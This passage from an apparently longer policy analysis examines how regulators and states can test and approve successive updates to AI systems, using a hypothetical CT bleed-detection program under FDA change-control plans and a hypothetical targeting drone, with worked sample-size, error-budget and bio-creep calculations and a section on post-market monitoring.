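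The low number of plans seems to support this criticism, but there are other possible explanations. Some makers expect no major changes, and others may prefer to start selling a first version before preparing a more complicated application. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and think there are barriers not yet identified. They also found that both experienced and less experienced makers had obtained plans.

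Yarmela Pavlovic, chief regulatory officer at the device maker Medtronic, told a panel that plans for approving changes in advance are "not a panacea for everything", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In her view, they are meant to reduce the number of reviews for changes that would otherwise need one. A plan loose enough to cover unforeseen changes would also be hard to test, because the maker and FDA could not agree on acceptance criteria for a change neither had imagined. Open-ended learning probably needs some other form of oversight rather than looser plans.

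A narrow plan still takes work to review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, praises PCCPs for setting the boundaries of acceptable change in advance, but notes that FDA has cut its workforce by about 15% while submissions are increasing. IMDRF expects plans to make first submissions more complex, and the plans will save FDA time only if makers use them often enough to avoid later submissions.

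### Are plans too secret?

The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Makers have a fair claim to keep their training methods and data sources private, and FDA reads the whole plan before authorizing it. But FDA's review ends before the updates begin. A hospital that receives version 4 of the CT program may not know what score that version had to reach, whether it reached that score on the hospital's brand of scanner, or how many earlier attempts failed.

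Publishing the acceptance criteria and each update's results would reveal little that a competitor could copy, because knowing that the CT program must detect 88% of bleeds on a new scanner does not help anyone build such a program. The radiology auditors want FDA to require standardized public reporting as a condition of authorizing a plan, including monitoring measures and the triggers for retraining. Until then, a hospital can ask for the same information in its purchase contract.

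## Setting the tests an updated system must pass

A target such as 88% sensitivity is incomplete until the maker says which scans the updated program must read, who decides whether each one shows a bleed, and how many scans the test needs. Changing any of these choices can make the same program fail a test it would have passed.

The most detailed official advice on such tests is still a draft. In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its life. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major trade associations thought it partly redundant. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, FDA made it a top priority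 for the following 12 months. As of early December, FDA does not appear to have finished it. The draft is not binding, but it is a good guide to what FDA's reviewers look for.

### Choosing the scans

FDA wants makers to keep test data away from developers and, in general, to collect it at different hospitals from the training data. A model can learn features of a scanner or hospital that have nothing to do with disease. If most of the bleeds in the training data came from one trauma center, the CT program might partly learn to recognize that center's scanner. It would then do well on test scans from that center and badly on scans from elsewhere. FDA generally considers a single test site inadequate and suggests that three or more sites in different parts of the United States may be appropriate.

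Only 5% of consecutive scans show a bleed, so collecting enough bleeds this way is slow. The maker could save time by pulling known bleeds from hospital archives, but these would not include the bleeds that radiologists overlooked, where the program could help most. Taking every scan from some past month avoids this bias, though specialists then have to relabel them all.

Makers also have to account for scans that the software rejects. Some devices discard poor images before analyzing them, and FDA warns that these may be the difficult cases. Suppose a test includes 363 scans with bleeds, and the CT program rejects 18 as unreadable and finds the bleed in 310 of the other 345. Its sensitivity is 90% if the maker ignores the rejected scans and 85% if it counts them as misses. FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and also calculating the worst-case result, which assumes the device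 would have got all of them wrong.

### Who decides the right answer

For most scans, the reference standard is the judgment of specialists, who also make mistakes. FDA asks makers to describe the specialists' qualifications, how much they disagreed and how they settled their disagreements. The specialists should not see the program's output, since they might tend to agree with it.

When disease is rare, small labeling errors can make a program seem to miss many more bleeds than it does. A set of 7,260 consecutive scans contains about 363 with a bleed and 6,897 without. If the specialists wrongly report a bleed on just 1% of the normal scans, they add 69 false bleeds. The program will correctly leave most of these unflagged, but each correct result will count as a miss. A program with 94% specificity that detects 90% of bleeds would appear to detect only 77%. Having a third specialist check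 every reported bleed would be well worth the cost.

### How many scans are enough

A program that finds 45 of 50 bleeds has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. Under the comparison FDA suggests, the lower end of this range (the lower confidence limit) has to be above the required minimum. FDA generally does not accept the measured figure alone as the main result.

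Suppose the maker expects the updated program to detect 90% of bleeds and wants to show that it detects more than 85%. It must first choose how often it will accept each of two mistakes. The usual one-sided error of 2.5% means that a program whose true sensitivity is only 85% would pass one test in 40. A power of 80% means that a program whose true sensitivity is 90% would pass four tests in five. The number of bleeds required is approximately

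n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where p₀ is the floor, p₁ is the expected sensitivity, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen error and power. With p₀ = 0.85 and p₁ = 0.90, the top line is 0.700 + 0.252 = 0.952. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 363 bleeds, or about 7,260 consecutive scans. To pass, the program must find at least 322 of the 363, or 88.7%.

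One good update in five would still fail this test. Raising the power to 90% takes 471 bleeds. A higher floor costs much more, because halving the gap between the floor and the expected result roughly quadruples the number of bleeds needed:

| What the maker wants to show | What it expects | Bleeds needed | Consecutive scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 85% | 90% | 363 | 7,260 |
| Sensitivity above 87.5% | 90% | About 1,300 | About 26,000 |
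| Sensitivity above 88% | 89% | About 8,100 | About 162,000 |

The last row is a problem for the change plan sketched earlier, which required at least 88% sensitivity on the new brand of scanner. The retrained program detected 89% of bleeds, and no maker is likely to collect 162,000 scans to confirm a margin of one point. If the plan accepted a measured 88% on 363 bleeds, a program with a true sensitivity of 86% would pass about 13% of the time. The plan should therefore say whether 88% is the minimum measured score or the minimum true sensitivity that the test must establish. A sensible version might require a measured score of at least 88% and proof that the true sensitivity is at least 85%.

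### Comparing the update with the approved version

FDA also expects a comparison with a clinician, an accepted device or standard care, made on the same patients. For an update, the obvious comparator is the approved baseline. Running both versions on the same scans removes the effect of some sets being harder than others.

It also reduces the number of scans needed. Suppose the two versions are equally sensitive overall but disagree on 4% of bleeds, each finding some that the other misses. To show that the new version is at most one percentage point worse, with the same error and power as before, the maker needs about

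n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.04 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,140 bleeds.

If it tested the versions on different patients, it would need about 14,100 bleeds for each.

Collecting even 3,140 bleeds would require nearly 63,000 consecutive scans. Four test hospitals that each scanned 10,000 heads a year would need more than 18 months to supply them, which would use up most of the time that advance approval saves. Allowing a loss of three points would cut the requirement to about 350 bleeds, but an update could then miss up to 15 more bleeds per 10,000 scans and stay within the limit. The maker can avoid some of this trade-off by using its years of archived scans from the existing brands.

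### Results for groups of patients

The FDA asks for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and equipment. It requires enough cases to prove performance in a group only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise, it requires only a reasonable number.

Such results can reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one. If 36 of the 363 bleeds are small and the program finds 32 of them, its true sensitivity for small bleeds could be from about 75% to 96%. Finding only 18 would be an obvious warning. If small bleeds are the main worry about an update, the maker should deliberately collect several hundred and set a separate criterion for them.

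Testing many groups also gives a system more chances to pass by luck. If a maker ran separate tests on five groups, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, and advertised whichever one passed, the chance of at least one false success could reach 12%. FDA therefore asks for a plan to control the overall error rate.

### Fixing the criteria beforehand

Suppose the updated program finds 320 of the 363 bleeds, two short of the pass mark. The developers review the 43 misses and find that seven came from a hospital with unusually thick image slices. They exclude those seven, and the program passes with 320 of 356. The exclusion might be reasonable, but they would not have looked for it if the program had found two more bleeds.

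To prevent this, FDA recommends that makers settle the study protocol and statistical analysis before the test begins. They should justify any repeated test or departure from the plan, and record differences between the version they tested and the version they release. In a PCCP, these commitments belong in the modification protocol. Even if a maker follows the protocol, reusing the same scans to test successive updates can gradually undermine it.

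### What makers of authorized devices have supplied

Public evidence for most AI devices falls well short of this. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the public FDA summaries of all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024. According to the summaries, 505 devices (56%) had a clinical performance study and 218 (24%) did not. The summaries for the other 180 did not include this information.

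Even where there was a study, the summaries often left out basic facts about it:

| Information about the 505 clinical studies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design not stated | 259 | 51% |
| Retrospective: used existing data | 193 | 38% |
| Prospective, not randomized | 41 | 8% |
| Randomized trial | 12 | 2% |
| Sensitivity reported | 183 | 36% |
| Separate results by sex | 145 | 29% |
| Separate results by age | 117 | 23% |

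A hospital could therefore find a sensitivity figure from a clinical study for only about a fifth of the 903 devices. The audit covers only what FDA published, and FDA reviewers may have seen more.

Evidence that patients do better is much rarer. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, because a 510(k) requires equivalence to an earlier product that may have little clinical support. Updates can inherit these gaps too. If nobody tested the approved version properly, a hospital learns very little from a finding that the new version is just as good.

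Weak evidence may also lead to recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product already on the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, and 109 of these concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

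The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" these numbers. The study also looked back at public records, so it cannot show that testing would have prevented the recalls. It left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it would miss a bad algorithm that a maker quietly repaired. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but did not list an adjustment for whether the product included hardware.

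Hardware appears to matter a lot for recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices from authorization to recall. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of software-only products. A maker can recall an AI-equipped scanner for a faulty cable, which no clinical study of its algorithm would have caught.

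Before adjustment, the recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study, 7.2% for those whose summaries did not mention one, and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for hardware and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices whose summaries did not mention a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with one. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. For a typical radiology product with hardware, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, again with wide intervals. Missing evidence is still a warning sign, but these figures do not support the claim that it nearly triples the risk for a software-only product like the CT program.

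### Testing the drone

The drone's reviewers decided that its software may mistake at most 1% of civilian vehicles for armored ones. Suppose an updated version makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean trials show only that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

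A requirement for a perfect record would reject many good drones. Allowing a few mistakes in a longer trial gives the same assurance and is fairer to the manufacturer:

| Mistakes allowed | Civilian vehicles needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a drone with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

By this measure, the drone's original desert trial fell just short. The drone mistook 5 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, a measured rate of 0.5%. But a drone with a true rate of 1% would make five or fewer mistakes in between 6% and 7% of such trials, slightly more than the 5% that a 95% bound permits. The trial would have met the standard with four mistakes. The reviewers had kept the automatic attack mode off in any case, but a state that wanted to switch it on would need a larger trial.

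The drone's approval also depends on an operator who confirms each target, so the state should test the software and operator together. Suppose operators catch 95% of the software's mistakes. With one mistaken proposal per patrol, forces would attack a civilian vehicle about once in 20 patrols. The update that lowered the confidence threshold produced four mistaken proposals per patrol, which would raise the rate to about one attack in five patrols. The operators might also become less careful. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, describes automation bias, in which people accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The FDA uses reader studies for a similar purpose, comparing how well doctors interpret images with and without a device.

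### Why a clean record may not hold in war

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which forces will use the drone. Trials on a test range can easily violate both assumptions. If the drone makes 300 passes over the same ten trucks, and its mistakes depend mainly on the truck, the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without an error show only that the error rate is below 26%. The trucks on a range may also be clean, empty and well spaced, while those in a war are often burned, overloaded or parked under netting.

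A trial may include too few rare vehicles to show how the drone handles them. If one civilian vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a trial with 1,000 vehicles will include about two. Even if the drone correctly ignores both, the upper bound on its error rate for ambulances is still 78%. The state would have to show the drone 300 ambulances deliberately, preferably of many types and from many angles. It should report those results separately, because including them in the total would greatly overstate how often the drone will encounter ambulances.

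An opponent is harder to deal with, because no sample of past conditions shows what they will do after studying the drone. Suppose the software fails only when a truck carries a long pipe at a certain angle, as in one of every 10,000 random scenes. A trial of 300 vehicles would almost certainly miss the failure. An opponent who discovered it could put pipes on hundreds of civilian trucks so that the drones would waste attacks on them, and the failure would suddenly become common. US policy therefore requires tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). One way to do this is to give a separate team the drone and several weeks to fool it. The team's successes do not give an error rate, but they show reviewers which conditions of use to tighten.

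### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce scenes that a test range cannot, such as children next to a personnel carrier or an ambulance in a sandstorm. It can also change one condition at a time, such as the height of the sun. If the drone's mistakes rise sharply once the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon, the reviewers learn where to set the limit for daylight use. After an update, engineers can run thousands of these scenes overnight before anyone books a test range.

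But 100,000 simulated trials without an error show that the drone's error rate is below 0.003% only for the simulator's vehicles, light and dust. To check the simulator's accuracy, engineers can recreate the desert trial in it. If the drone misidentifies 0.1% of simulated civilian vehicles but 0.5% of real ones, the simulated scenes are too easy, at least in the desert. Nobody can check the simulated sandstorm this way without flying in a real one. FDA applies similar caution to synthetic medical data, which it lets makers submit but wants them to explain fully, including how they generated the data and why it suits the purpose.

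### No agreed error rate for lawful targeting

Much less is public about how armed forces test AI than about how medical devices are tested. The Congressional Research Service lists what tests must show under Directive 3000.09. A weapon must cope with adaptive opponents and complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. It must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". None of these requirements includes a number, so "minimize" could mean a 1% chance of failure or a 0.01% chance. Congress is due a report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons each year through 2029, but outsiders have no public collection of test summaries to study, as Windecker and colleagues had for medical devices.

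There is no agreed figure in international practice either. Boulanin, writing after a 2015 seminar with officials from six countries, found no established standards for conducting weapons reviews. He thought reviewers should confirm that a weapon's target recognition was accurate and reliable in the environment where forces would use the weapon. He warned that proper tests would require considerable money and expertise, and hoped states would share methods to cut the cost. More than a decade later, states still choose their own thresholds and rarely disclose them.

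A state could fix an absolute limit, as the drone's reviewers did, but their 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. On a patrol with 200 civilian vehicles and 10 armored ones, a drone at that limit would on average propose two of the civilian vehicles and nine of the armored ones as targets, so nearly one target in five would be civilian. A limit on the civilian share of proposed targets would be closer to what matters, but that share depends on the traffic where the drone flies, so the state would have to set the limit for the busiest area it was willing to permit.

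Alternatively, it could compare the drone with trained soldiers looking at the same images, much as FDA allows a clinician to serve as the comparator for a device. This would tie the standard to something armed forces already accept. If soldiers mistook 2% of the civilian vehicles and the drone mistook 0.5%, there would be a strong case that the drone was an improvement. But soldiers in a quiet room are probably more accurate than soldiers under fire. The drone's errors are also more dangerous than one soldier's, because a flaw in an update can cause every drone in the fleet to make the same mistake at once. It would be reasonable to require the drone to do clearly better than people, and to test it on vehicles that people rarely get wrong, such as marked ambulances.

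A state that chooses its limit after seeing the test results can always find one that the drone meets. States have some reason to keep their limits secret, since an opponent could use them to plan deceptions, but they have no comparable reason to delay choosing them.

Reviewers can establish whether a vehicle was a tractor, but the reference answer for proportionality is in doubt because competent lawyers differ on whether expected civilian harm would be excessive. If a state ever wanted software to help with that judgment, it could borrow the FDA's practice of measuring disagreement among the experts who supply the reference answers. Several lawyers would assess the same scenarios separately, and the test would include only those on which nearly all agreed. The software's performance on the other scenarios would be unknown, so a commander would have to decide those without it.

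## Controlling errors across a long series of updates

A maker can test every update properly and still end up with a much worse product. Suppose each new version of the CT program is allowed to be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one it replaces. Ten updates could lower its sensitivity from 90% to 70% even though each one passed its test, and the program would miss 150 bleeds per 10,000 scans instead of 50.

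Every test result in that example was correct because the rules permitted each loss, but test results can also be wrong. If a maker proposes 20 harmful updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Few makers would propose 20 harmful updates in a row, but nobody knows before testing which updates are harmful. A reviewer therefore needs one limit on the total permitted loss and another on the total chance of a mistaken approval.

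### Bio-creep

Statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine treatments, explains it with three drugs. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial shows that drug C is not much worse than B. C may still have lost much of A's benefit, since nobody has compared the two. Software makers can repeat this process far more often than drug companies because updates are quick and cheap to release.

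Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated long series of updates under six approval policies. They called an update acceptable if it was at most five points worse than the earlier version on sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one of them. The policies were:

- approve everything
- approve nothing after the first version
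- approve an update that tests as acceptable compared with the latest approved version
- approve an update that tests as acceptable compared with the original version
- require acceptability compared with every version approved so far, and limit the expected number of bad approvals
- make the same comparisons, but tolerate more bad approvals if the software is also making proven improvements

A bad approval is one where the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version, even if it is acceptable compared with the last one. The fifth policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds. Each test used part of that allowance, which became available again once the test left the window.

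The sixth policy divided the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. A new benchmark was a version proven better than the previous benchmark. Feng, Emerson and Simon counted benchmarks rather than all approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two nearly equal versions.

The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version in four simulations. The sixth policy did about as well as the fifth in all of them.

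| Updates the maker proposes | No updates | Compare with latest | Compare with original | Limit bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly getting worse | 78.8% | 71.5% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Improving, then alternately worsening and improving | 69.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 79.9% |
| Retrained on growing data | 57.4% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Much better each time | 68.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

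In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the worse measure alternating from one proposal to the next. Comparing each proposal only with the latest version let both measures fall by about seven points. Comparing only with the original version prevented this decline, but in the second simulation it let the software lose much of its earlier gains. These results support FDA's advice to compare each update with both versions, though following that advice does not by itself limit mistaken approvals over a long series.

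The main drawback of the stricter policies was delay. When the maker retrained on growing data, sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 82.5% with the limit on bad approvals and 92.2% when every update was approved immediately. The final versions were almost equally good, but patients would have waited longer for them under the limit.

### How a test set wears out

These policies tested updates on newly collected data. A maker that reuses its test scans has another problem, because each result reveals something about those scans. Suppose the CT program's developers try 15 retrained versions on the same 363 bleeds and keep every adjustment that raises the score. Some adjustments will help only with those scans, even if the developers never see them and don't intend to cheat.

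Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case. They started with the best possible model, so no change could improve it, and let a developer try 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The developer learned only whether each change passed, and pushed further in any direction that did. Each test had a 10% error rate. At least one inferior version passed in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.)

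Their method for reusing test data safely works as follows:

1. The developer submits an update and learns only whether it passed. A score would reveal much more about the test cases.
2. The method counts every test the developer might face. The second update may depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second tests and four possible third tests. In total, T updates give 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests, which is 7 for three updates and 32,767 for 15.
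3. Before testing begins, the developer divides a fixed error budget among the possible tests. A budget of 10% means at most a 10% chance of approving even one unacceptable update.
4. When an update passes, its share of the budget moves to later tests. This is safe because a correct approval is not an error, and if the approval was wrong, the event that the budget limits has already happened.
5. The method relaxes the thresholds for versions that resemble each other, because their tests tend to go wrong together.

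With three updates and equal shares, the first test has an error rate of 1.4%. If the first update passes and its whole share is transferred to the second test, that test's error rate can be 2.9%. If the second update also passes, the third test's rate can be 4.3%. A confident developer could instead assign the whole 10% to the first test and transfer it to the next test after each pass. Every update would then have an easy threshold until one failed, after which the developer would need new test data.

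In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 updates, equal shares without recycling led to two approvals on average. Recycling raised this to 4.5, and also accounting for the similarity between versions raised it to as many as 5.5. The best variant requires the developer to specify in advance exactly how it would retrain the model, which a developer with a PCCP has largely done already. Feng and colleagues found the same ranking of methods, but smaller differences, when they used intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure.

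Four of the six authors worked at FDA, which expects its research on evolving models to inform the design of PCCPs. But telling developers only "pass" or "fail" conflicts with openness. The CT program's plan promised users new test results with every update, including results by age, sex and size of bleed. If those results came from the hidden scans, the developers could learn from them too. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) recommends separate data for reporting performance, which would solve the problem but require a second set of scans.

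### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the approved baseline | Total loss since the last full review | The software may lose later improvements |
| Fixed error budget | Chance of any mistaken approval | Larger tests |
| New hidden test data | Tuning to old test cases | About 7,260 more scans for each set of 363 bleeds |
| Cap on the number of updates | Total loss and mistaken approvals | Useful updates wait |
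| Periodic full review | Problems that the routine tests do not measure | Reviewers' time |

Keeping to an error budget requires fewer extra cases than one might expect. To keep the total error at 5% over 20 updates, a reviewer can allow each test an error of 0.25%. The earlier test of whether the CT program's sensitivity exceeds 85% needed 363 bleeds at an error of 2.5%, and it needs about 630 at 0.25%.

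If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the shares can shrink. With a total budget B, update number k gets

6B ÷ (π²k²),

and the shares never add up to more than B. For a 5% budget, the first update gets 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the twentieth 0.008%. The same sensitivity test then needs about 340, 870 and 1,030 bleeds respectively.

An updated program can score higher simply because the new test cases are easier, a risk that *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) points out for medical models that change in stages. The maker should therefore also run the approved baseline on the new scans. If both versions score three points higher than before, the scans have changed and the program has probably not improved.

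A cap on the number of updates is simple to enforce but crude. If each of five harmful updates has a 5% chance of passing, there is still a 23% chance that at least one passes. Makers would also combine several changes in each release, making it harder to tell from a failed test which change was at fault.

Periodic reviews can let small losses accumulate. If each full review sets a new baseline that may be two points worse than the last, five reviews can lose ten points. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "bridge test" that compares each new baseline with the one it replaces, so that the total loss permitted since the original baseline stays explicit. Reviews are still necessary because Feng, Emerson and Simon found that their automatic policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating.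 They suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

Controlling errors across a long series of updates would be manageable for medical software updated at the pace of some current products. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a program whose developer installed its third update in month 9 of monitoring and its fourth in month 15. Testers checked the program after each update. At that pace, 20 updates would take about ten years.

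### Tests of approval rules on trained models

Independent comparisons of successive versions of medical AI products are rare. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) found no earlier independent study of how versions of that tuberculosis software differed. Most of the recent tests of approval rules use updates that researchers made themselves.

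In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested rules for accepting updates on 76 real datasets and clinical tasks, using fairly simple models that read tables of data. When a rule accepted any apparent gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. For apparent gains of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono's stricter rule chose each update on one part of the data, judged it on another, and required a clear minimum gain. At most 1.1% of the updates it accepted on the real data were false improvements. But Sunaryono judged each update separately, so the results do not show what happens over a series of updates.

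*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) provides an error budget for an unlimited series of updates. The method runs the old and new models on the same incoming cases, and experts label only some of the cases where the models disagree, since cases where they agree cannot change the difference in accuracy. The method was tested on 785 pairs of models, including 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models. Of the harmless updates it could certify, it approved 56% without any expert labels. In the main tests, it caught 98.6% of the updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points.

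This would suit a hospital that could run two versions of the CT program side by side, but the hospital would have to set the tolerance carefully. Only 5% of scans show a bleed, so a one-point loss of accuracy over all scans could hide a 20-point loss of sensitivity. To limit the loss of sensitivity to one point, the hospital would have to set the tolerance at 0.05% of all scans. Balachandran also maintains that the error budget rules out bio-creep, but it rules out only the bio-creep caused by mistaken approvals. Each approval still permits a small loss compared with the current version, and those losses can add up.

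A rule that approves an update unless a test detects harm is particularly dangerous. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that affected 32 groups of cases and made one group slightly worse than allowed. This type of rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, because a small loss is hard to detect. A rule that required proof of acceptable performance in every group released it in 2.6%. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, however, the stricter rule rejected every update for lack of evidence.

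Some researchers doubt that strict rules are worth the trouble. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that improve themselves, cites a finding by Hu and Tang that the statistical rules they tested produced no better final score than keeping every apparent gain. That may be enough to persuade a developer, but a reviewer also has to consider the patients exposed to a bad version before a later one repairs it. *TAME* warns that a good average can hide losses in one category.

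All these guarantees depend on test cases that represent future use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods for controlling bio-creep work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested a case in which the ranking of versions kept changing. In that case, average sensitivity was 68.7% with their limit on bad approvals and 71.2% with no updates. When Balachandran simulated bursts of drift, the method's 95% intervals missed the true value in 15.9% of runs, though regularly restarting the calculation reduced this to 6.5%.

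Simulation can supply new test cases if the simulator is accurate. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) let a language model repeatedly revise two statistical analysis programs and tested each revision on newly simulated data. One program judged whether two versions of a drug deliver the same dose to the body, and the other judged whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. They aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Without checks, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With a lifetime error budget, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the programs kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given them. Drug study results, however, are much easier to simulate than brain scans or battlefields.

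### A series of small drone updates

Suppose the drone's manufacturer releases five small updates, and the state tests each one on the 1,000 civilian vehicles from the original desert trial. No single update would clearly be a material change, so none would need a legal review under the material-change trigger.

| Version | Change | Civilian vehicles mistaken for armored ones | Increase since last version | Increase since approval |
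|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved baseline | 5 | – | – |
| 2 | Compresses images to save power | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Lowers confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.88 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Adds newer armored vehicles to training data | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | Processes images faster | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | Lowers threshold from 0.88 to 0.86 | 14 | 2 | 9 |

All five updates would pass a rule that allowed each version two more mistakes than the previous one. But on a patrol with 200 civilian vehicles, version 6 would propose nearly three of them as targets, compared with one for version 1. If operators still caught 95% of the mistakes, forces would attack a civilian vehicle on about one patrol in seven instead of one in 20.

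Under a baseline rule, the state would compare every version with version 1 and have the lawyers review the drone once its error rate had risen by more than, say, three mistakes per 1,000. Version 3 would trigger a review while the drone was still within the state's 1% limit.

Comparing each version with the baseline also makes the decline easier to detect. Suppose no version corrected an old mistake. Two new mistakes in one update are weak evidence of decline, because if the two versions were equally accurate, both differences would be mistakes by the new one a quarter of the time. By version 5, there are seven new mistakes relative to the baseline. If version 5 were as accurate as the baseline, the chance that all seven differences would be its mistakes is less than 1%.

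The state should withhold the trial images from the manufacturer and tell it only whether each version passed. Because the opponent's vehicles and decoys will change, the state also needs to add recent images and run version 1 on those too.

Conditions of use can also change gradually. If six successive orders each let the drone fly ten minutes closer to sunset, it will be flying an hour later than its reviewers intended, near the dusk conditions in which it misidentified 5% of civilian vehicles. The software would be identical, so tests on the old daylight images would not reveal the problem. The state therefore has to record changes in hours, places and targets since the approval, as well as changes in the software.

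Under FDA's 510(k) route, each maker has to show equivalence only to an earlier product, called a predicate, so a product's use can move far from the original over a series of clearances. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test cleared in 2008, which identifies where a tumor originated, to a 2005 predicate that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders. That product's own predicate was a 1995 kit that tested for illicit drugs. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* argues that such small steps have let entirely new devices reach the market without the stricter premarket approval.

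If the lawyers approve version 3 of the drone, it becomes the new baseline and the allowance of three mistakes resets. The 1% limit should stay the same. Otherwise the lawyers could permit a few more mistakes at each review, and the drone would keep getting worse with each approved version.

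## Monitoring systems in service and withdrawing approval

A system can pass every test before release and still fail in service because its inputs change or the tests missed a flaw. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the software was raising false alarms. False alarms are hard to overlook because each one interrupts someone, but a hospital will probably notice that software has started missing cases only if it decided beforehand what to measure.

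### What to watch

| Signal | Example from the CT program | When the hospital has it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brand of scanner, thickness of image slices, patients' ages | At once | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of scans flagged | At once | A rise in missed bleeds |
| Overrides by users | Flags that radiologists dismiss | Within hours | Errors that the users also overlook |
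| Confirmed errors | Bleeds that radiologists reported but the program did not flag | Hours to weeks | Bleeds that nobody found |

The share of scans flagged is easy to track but is a poor measure of missed bleeds. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%, the program flags about 102 of every 1,000 scans, of which 45 show a bleed. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would flag 97. At a hospital that does 40 scans a day, flags would drop from 4.1 a day to 3.9, too small a change to tell from chance. A fall in specificity to 88% would be much easier to see, because the program would flag 159 scans per 1,000.

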